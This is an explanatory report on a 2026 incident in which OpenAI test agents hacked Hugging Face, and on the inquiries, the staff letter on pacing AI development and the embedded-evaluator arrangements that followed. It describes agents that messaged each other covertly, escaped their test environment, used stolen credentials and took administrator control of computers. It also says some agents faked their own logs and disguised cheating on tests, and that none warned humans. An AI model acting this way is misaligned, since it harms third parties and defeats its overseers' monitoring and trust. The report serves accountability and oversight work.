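OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model that it never meant to release. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to message each other, got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attacker had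 reached OpenAI's data. It found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### Calls for an inquiry

OpenAI's first statement gave only an outline of the incident, and people outside the company soon asked for more. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted 13 points for OpenAI to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, wanted far more detail about the incident and about how companies use their own AI internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported these demands on 24 July. By then, OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then asked OpenAI to release the details for others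 to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

METR published a more general proposal on 28 July that AI companies should log every serious case of agents misbehaving and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would establish what happened and look for the cause in the model's training. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

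The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood would assess how its models had behaved. METR's proposal can't have influenced this decision much, since the two sides must already have been negotiating. The demands of the previous week are a more likely cause, though OpenAI also had reason to want a credible outside account of an attack it had failed to notice for a week.

Other groups wanted the government to investigate. MeriTalk reported that a coalition of AI policy and safety organisations asked the Trump administration on 30 July to open an inquiry with the help of independent auditors. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) made a similar request to Congress the next day. A congressional committee could have subpoenaed documents, whereas METR's team had to accept what OpenAI offered.

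### OpenAI's terms

The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Greenblatt, who worked for METR under contract. They could read the agents' records only at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. OpenAI first invited them for two days and eventually gave them six.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions OpenAI agreed to. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI added the last question and chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything the team read dated from the final week.

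The table compares METR's proposal of 28 July with what its investigators got.

| What METR thought investigators should have | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board that week |
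| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Tests of whether the agents would have done something worse | Out of scope |
| A judgement on whether the company's remedies would work | Out of scope |

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

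### How two days became six

When the investigators arrived on 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. They asked for more and received about 200, then the full contents of the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how much was missing, and OpenAI invited them back.

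The investigators proposed a much fuller set of records, but OpenAI said it would take too long to put together. On their second visit, they checked how complete their existing records were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. Their second draft warned that they had probably seen less than half of the attack.

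OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could understand and check. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the source of six more.

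The clearest effect the outsiders had on OpenAI was that it eventually supplied most of the records they had requested in writing, though no law required it to. The investigators had little to bargain with except a published statement that they had missed most of the attack. OpenAI may also have wanted the fuller records for its own report, but it had turned down a similar request less than two weeks earlier.

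The extra days changed the findings a good deal. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

### Using AI to read the records

The message board held more than 70,000 messages and files, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Three people couldn't read all of that in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

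These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the AI's main fault was being "very credulous". In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description. The AI reviewing it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI to check, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

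Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, though they saw no specific sign of it. They also said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

Some of the investigators' findings depend more than others on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. A plain text search can identify the agents that used the message board, so the figure of about 1,200 is fairly reliable. The estimate that 700 of them joined the attack came from asking GPT-5.6 Sol to classify their behaviour. So did the reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans, as opposed to automated checks. If the model took the agents' statements at face value, it would probably miss that kind of deception.

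### What OpenAI removed

The investigators could freely describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the research model.

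The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. The investigators had negotiated the right to include such a statement. It is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't cover changes the investigators made themselves. After several rounds of comments from OpenAI, they corrected errors and adjusted the structure, emphasis and tone. METR published only the final text, so readers can't see what changed, although they could with its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report.

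In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this concern affected their decisions about drafting and redactions. They said they still stood by their conclusions.

### Two reports on one day

OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. METR's 91-page report concentrated on one week, while OpenAI's 38-page report covered more than two months. OpenAI had read METR's drafts, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

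The public learned several things only from the outsiders:

- More than 90% of the agents that were established on the message board when the attack began soon joined in.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and others pressed them to do it.
- No agent tried to warn a human. The investigators found between three and six that briefly considered it.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained faked records of an agent's actions.

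OpenAI alone covered the periods before and after the attack, as well as the models' training:

- Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed this late that month.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.
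- Cheating and serious unauthorised communication had both become more common during training that contributed to the research model.

The two reports give different accounts of the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's team found faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, although every case they found was a small and obvious test. Both reports could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received. But METR's investigators guessed that a grader would have read transcripts like theirs, so OpenAI needs to explain the difference.

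OpenAI and METR also disagreed about the motive. In July, OpenAI said its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. METR's team found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, partly accepts this, but the technical report still describes an attempt to steal solutions. METR's version is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests of AI, because it means the agents put most of their effort into disguising their cheating.

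Neither company staff nor outsiders have published the full record. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

### Scope and independence

One critic was Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is Greenblatt's boss. He told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own computers probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

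His objection is strong. The outsiders spent six days on the part of the incident that Hugging Face had already made public and was itself investigating. The missed warnings in May and June reveal the most about how OpenAI is run, but the public has only OpenAI's account of them. That account is fairly candid, though nobody outside the company has checked it.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the secrecy. She said outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies that make them also have intellectual property to protect.

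Air-crash investigations show how outsiders can investigate a company independently. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has a legal duty to investigate civil air crashes. It can inspect the wreckage, take records and summon witnesses without the airline's consent, and it decides which questions to ask. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer usually help to establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the analysis and publishes it without their approval. It keeps some material private, including cockpit sound recordings. The board can recommend changes but can't order anyone to make them, whereas METR's team had agreed not to assess OpenAI's remedies.

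One advantage of a voluntary investigation is speed. METR published within about six weeks of the attack, while the board often takes a year or more to finish a major case. By then, an AI company may have replaced the models involved several times. A law could allow for both a quick first account and a slower inquiry into the causes, much as METR suggested in July.

OpenAI replied to the criticism by saying it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to use what it learned to better support future investigations. METR's team also called it an excellent precedent and thanked OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was ongoing.

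The precedent has had some effect. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR later began investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In September, Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

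### What followed

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

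The attack explains these changes much better than the outside investigation does. OpenAI had shut down the research model before METR's team arrived, and the team was not allowed to recommend remedies. OpenAI said the outsiders' work had informed its analysis, but did not name any remedy that came from it.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked in a letter for the agents' logs, hearings and a full investigation. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its own publications and the METR and Redwood report. Casar called the reply insufficient because OpenAI still had not provided the logs. An outside report can help a company that presents it as a substitute for the records, even if the report was never intended for that purpose.

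The incident also gave supporters of regulation an example to cite. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it showed why companies should have to report such failures. He also asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which has similar aims. Senator Amy Klobuchar told a hearing that she and Senator John Thune would move a new AI bill right after the August recess, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The two had been working on AI legislation since 2023, so the attack may have made their effort more urgent but did not start it.

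On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's publications may matter more to that claim than METR's. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". METR's team saw almost nothing from May and June, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over its records from those months.

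## The staff letter on pacing AI development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including a chief executive, published a letter about how fast AI is improving. They addressed it to the US government, whereas Google's staff had sent their protest over drones to their own chief executive.

### What the letter asked for

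*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has a good way to slow everyone down together. The letter therefore asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

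They didn't specify the tools, which would presumably include a reliable measure of how fast AI is improving, a way to check that a company or country is keeping to a limit, and some agreement about who sets the limit.

The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign it even if they doubted the time for a slowdown had come. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether or when slowing AI development might be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, signed the same letter because he thinks the world is in a deadly race and has to slow down to survive.

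Some press coverage missed this distinction. In CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

The request was modest, but it rested on large claims. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They are unsure how much of this is right, but they support preparing anyway, as long as the preparations would do little harm if the fears proved overblown.

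### Who signed it

The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication and later passed 1,300. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared the first evening's signature counts for three companies with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
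| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are small compared with the 97% of OpenAI's staff who had threatened to leave in 2023, but the signatories were unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of his co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief AI scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and the head of AI safety at Google also signed. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 complaining about "shiny products", signed as an Anthropic employee. Thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

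OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might eventually accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for tools for pacing AI development. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google told Bloomberg only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely". Meta declined to comment to CNN.

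### Did staff move their leaders?

Amodei's signature is hard to call internal advocacy, since he runs the company and the letter didn't ask any company to do anything. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, but the letter didn't ask for this.

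Staff may still have changed their leaders' minds. Employees were circulating the petition before it was published, as Bloomberg reported at the time. Amodei also seems to have been much less interested in slowing down at the start of the year. thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* reports that Amodei's January essay said flatly that others would go ahead regardless and ruled out doing very much about it. By September he had given an essay the same title as the letter.

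Anthropic had changed its position before the letter. On 4 June it published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, and said the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work. The letter requested something close to this eight weeks later. Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had also called for an international body to set standards for the most advanced models.

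The request also suited Anthropic, because its February safety policy had made the strictest safeguards depend on what competitors did, and only governments could impose safeguards on all of those competitors.

At Anthropic, the leaders probably used their staff's support for a position they already held, though the public dates don't rule out that employees had persuaded them in private before June. The letter's influence at OpenAI is harder to judge. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" on the day the letter came out and a week after his company had disclosed the hack, so either could have prompted him. The letter looks most like internal advocacy at Google and Meta, where senior people signed a request that their employers had not endorsed.

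Schulman thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A researcher at OpenAI and one at Google may both privately think AI is moving too fast, but neither can count on the other until both have said so publicly. The same is true of executives. If this was the letter's main effect, the letter would have mattered even where leaders already agreed with it, because they could now see that important people at rival companies did too.

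### Three departures in two weeks

Employees gave up very little by signing the letter, especially at a company whose chief executive had signed it. Jacob Coxon gave up much more by resigning. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He announced his resignation on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested.

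Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, not that it was fake. He said people who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

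Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. It also drew an unusual reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit gave Hubinger's voice a much larger audience, since few people outside the field would have read his estimate on an ordinary day.

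Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August, before Coxon resigned, to join METR. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, and Coxon's post made him want to do it sooner. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), published on 11 September, he argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum safety standards, and let independent assessors check that they met those standards. Unlike Coxon, he had found a job where he could work on some of this himself.

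Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

### Amodei's September essay

The day after Benton's post, Amodei published an essay that went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." This was a call to slow down now, though he said it did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps:

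1. Every leading company would give outside evaluators inside its offices access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

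Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. He now thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Altman agreed the same day that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

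The resignations probably don't explain Anthropic's decision to let outsiders work permanently in its offices. The essay appeared four days after Coxon's post, and Anthropic promised a form of independent assessment the day after Benton asked for it, but a company is unlikely to make such a decision that quickly. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build new models, and the Hugging Face hack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. On 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into another organisation's system during a test, as Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*.

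Coxon's resignation may have affected when the essay came out and certainly gave it a larger audience, but the resignation probably didn't produce the plan.

### What Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic had paused some work before Amodei wrote the essay. After disclosing three incidents in July, it suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by 1 September. The incidents are enough to explain that pause without any staff pressure.

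The November measures are a better test, because Anthropic said no incident prompted them. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. It was delaying the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

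These are changes in practice, and they fit Amodei's September promise. They fit the staff letter much less closely, because it asked for tools that would work on every company and these limits apply only to Anthropic. In November, OpenAI came a little closer to what the letter asked for by publishing a record of how well its base models predict text and suggesting it as one way to measure progress, as thezvi mentions in *AI #197*.

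### Why six weeks may amount to three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland published the estimate for the group but thinks it is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

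Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The six-week figure is the delay to the start of one training run. In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas and improving their existing models, and the January run can use what they learn. The new model will arrive later than planned, but it should be better than one started in November. The company's main loss is some weeks of help from the new model, and it already has a fairly good one to work with.

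Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead by waiting six weeks if a rival doesn't wait too. A delay can therefore set the company back and still do little to postpone the danger for everyone else.

In the forecasters' model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect, although it sounds smaller, because it applies to every new AI model. If a company trained six models in a row, its researchers would spend 12 weeks working with an older model than they could have used. Newer models also speed up the research that produces the next ones, so the lost time accumulates. The table gives Lifland's estimates for the first two milestones. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model. Amodei wants the law to require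 the longer wait.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These are all medians with wide uncertainty, based on the assumption that the rule applies throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Even so, they fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

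The two-to-three-day estimate is only a partial measure of the training delay, because Anthropic's main stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if the next dangerous capability arrives on almost the same date. To judge the delay, outsiders will need to know what Anthropic improved as well as when the run began.

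### The charge of self-interest

Critics pointed out that Anthropic's warnings suited its plans to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the June report came days after Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's second essay followed 11 days later.

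Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against the training delay. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to start. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. It meanwhile kept releasing new models, in September and again ten days before the listing. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

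The delay was probably real. Anthropic had already told investors in its listing documents on 26 October that there was a delay of "more than a month", and warned that safety measures could cost it revenue. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, as Tech Trenches accepts. The objection that outsiders can't check the details is stronger, and the remedy is to give evaluators better access.

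A slowdown could also benefit Anthropic by holding back its competitors. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the field, and that a general speed limit would make it harder for others to catch up. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to keep an American monopoly on advanced technology. But the request could be sensible even if it is self-interested, and Amodei has at least accepted some limits on his own company first.

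President Trump, whose government the letter had addressed, rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, he also called the whole thing a conspiracy. But the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is a small part of what the signatories wanted, and governments have other reasons to want one.

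Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier, which would make a speed limit hard to enforce. Other critics think pacing is too timid. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume only if the negotiations fail. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and because he believes it can be built safely.

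### The antitrust suit

Benton warned on 11 September that companies would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to restrain themselves. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

US law lets rival companies reach the same decision separately, but agreeing to hold back their products can be illegal. Altman's and Musk's posts show that they agreed with Amodei's opinion, not that they promised him to slow down. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as having written that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards". Joint standards that limited how fast companies could improve their models would be much closer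 to what the subscribers complained about.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could hold talks about safety. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for an exemption. The legal risk of such talks helps explain why the staff letter asked for government support, and why Anthropic has so far slowed down only on its own. A company that does not want to slow down can also cite this risk as a respectable reason to refuse.

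## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An AI company can let outsiders inspect it without an agreement with its rivals, so inspection carries less antitrust risk than a joint speed limit. Amodei had made inspection the first step of his September plan, which called for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

Earlier evaluators mostly saw what they thought to ask for and the company agreed to share. A team working inside the company can read ordinary project notes, talk to engineers and find problems that nobody mentioned. But the public learns about those problems only if the team can publish them, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of the autumn negotiating over publication.

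### How the terms changed

Reuters reported much of the negotiation, which ran alongside several public events:

- 12 September: Amodei promises to take in embedded evaluators and Altman promises similar access at OpenAI. That month, Amodei also says evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agrees that they should have "editorial independence".
- Late September: leading AI companies sign a White House accord that includes independent evaluation.
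- 30 September: METR's president gives evidence to a Senate subcommittee, published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).
- 5 October: both companies still want strict control over what evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.
- 8 October: Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appear to have moved on, according to one person.
- 12 to 14 October: Reuters publishes its report on the dispute.
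- 14 October: METR proposes that companies allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.
- 15 October: Anthropic announces its terms.

Reuters published its report after Anthropic's position had begun to change, so the publication can't have caused the change. The reporters' questions might have, since companies usually hear from reporters before a story runs, but nobody has said when Anthropic received them. METR published its conditions even later, although it may have shared them with Anthropic privately first.

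The accord, the Senate hearing and an open letter from researchers all came before 5 October, when both companies were still refusing. These events may have made refusal more embarrassing, but they don't explain why Anthropic changed its position that week.

Bargaining is a more likely cause. In two published reviews that spring, METR had asked Anthropic to give up its power to block reports. METR had its own funding, and few other organisations could do the work. Anthropic had promised the public independent evaluation, and that promise would have lost credibility if the best-known evaluator had withdrawn. This is an inference, because neither side has published an account of the talks.

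The change may also have been smaller than it looked. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, while it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. Both accounts could be accurate if Reuters' sources were talking mainly about new evaluators.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, gave a more critical account of the talks. In a statement quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Balesni described outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

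### What each evaluator can see and publish

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, but OpenAI does not. In November, OpenAI announced separate agreements with four organisations, including Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that examines what happens inside a model as it works.

| Evaluator | Work and access | Publication | Redactions and disputes |
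|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier: SecureBio | Narrow reviews, starting with the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic decides |
| Anthropic, second tier: nobody named | More information than the first tier | No approval needed | Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier: METR, six people | Internal tools and staff, much as for Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified |
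| OpenAI: Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, using selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain their effect |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
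| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model and its training records | METR publishes its findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, using a handful of models and selected records | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions. Disputes can go to executives and a board committee |

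METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access. Its members have company computers and desks, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team's work is closed even to other METR researchers who have projects with Anthropic.

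At OpenAI, evaluators have much less freedom to talk to staff. The company chooses whom Apollo can speak with. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who wants to report a skipped test would have to do so with the company's knowledge.

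Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx considered staff interviews important because employees can point out an evaluator's blind spots.

The ban on publishing results about internal models seriously limits Transluce. Most of the agents in the records of the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report, but it could not tell the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

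Zvi's more basic objection is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Apollo may find that OpenAI's monitors miss some kinds of deception without checking whether OpenAI ran the pre-release tests it had promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

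OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce also plan to follow the first pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect model release decisions. Starting small is reasonable, but Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a trial period, and the November terms fall well short of that.

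### The open letter and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as plants in Gujarat once chose their own auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

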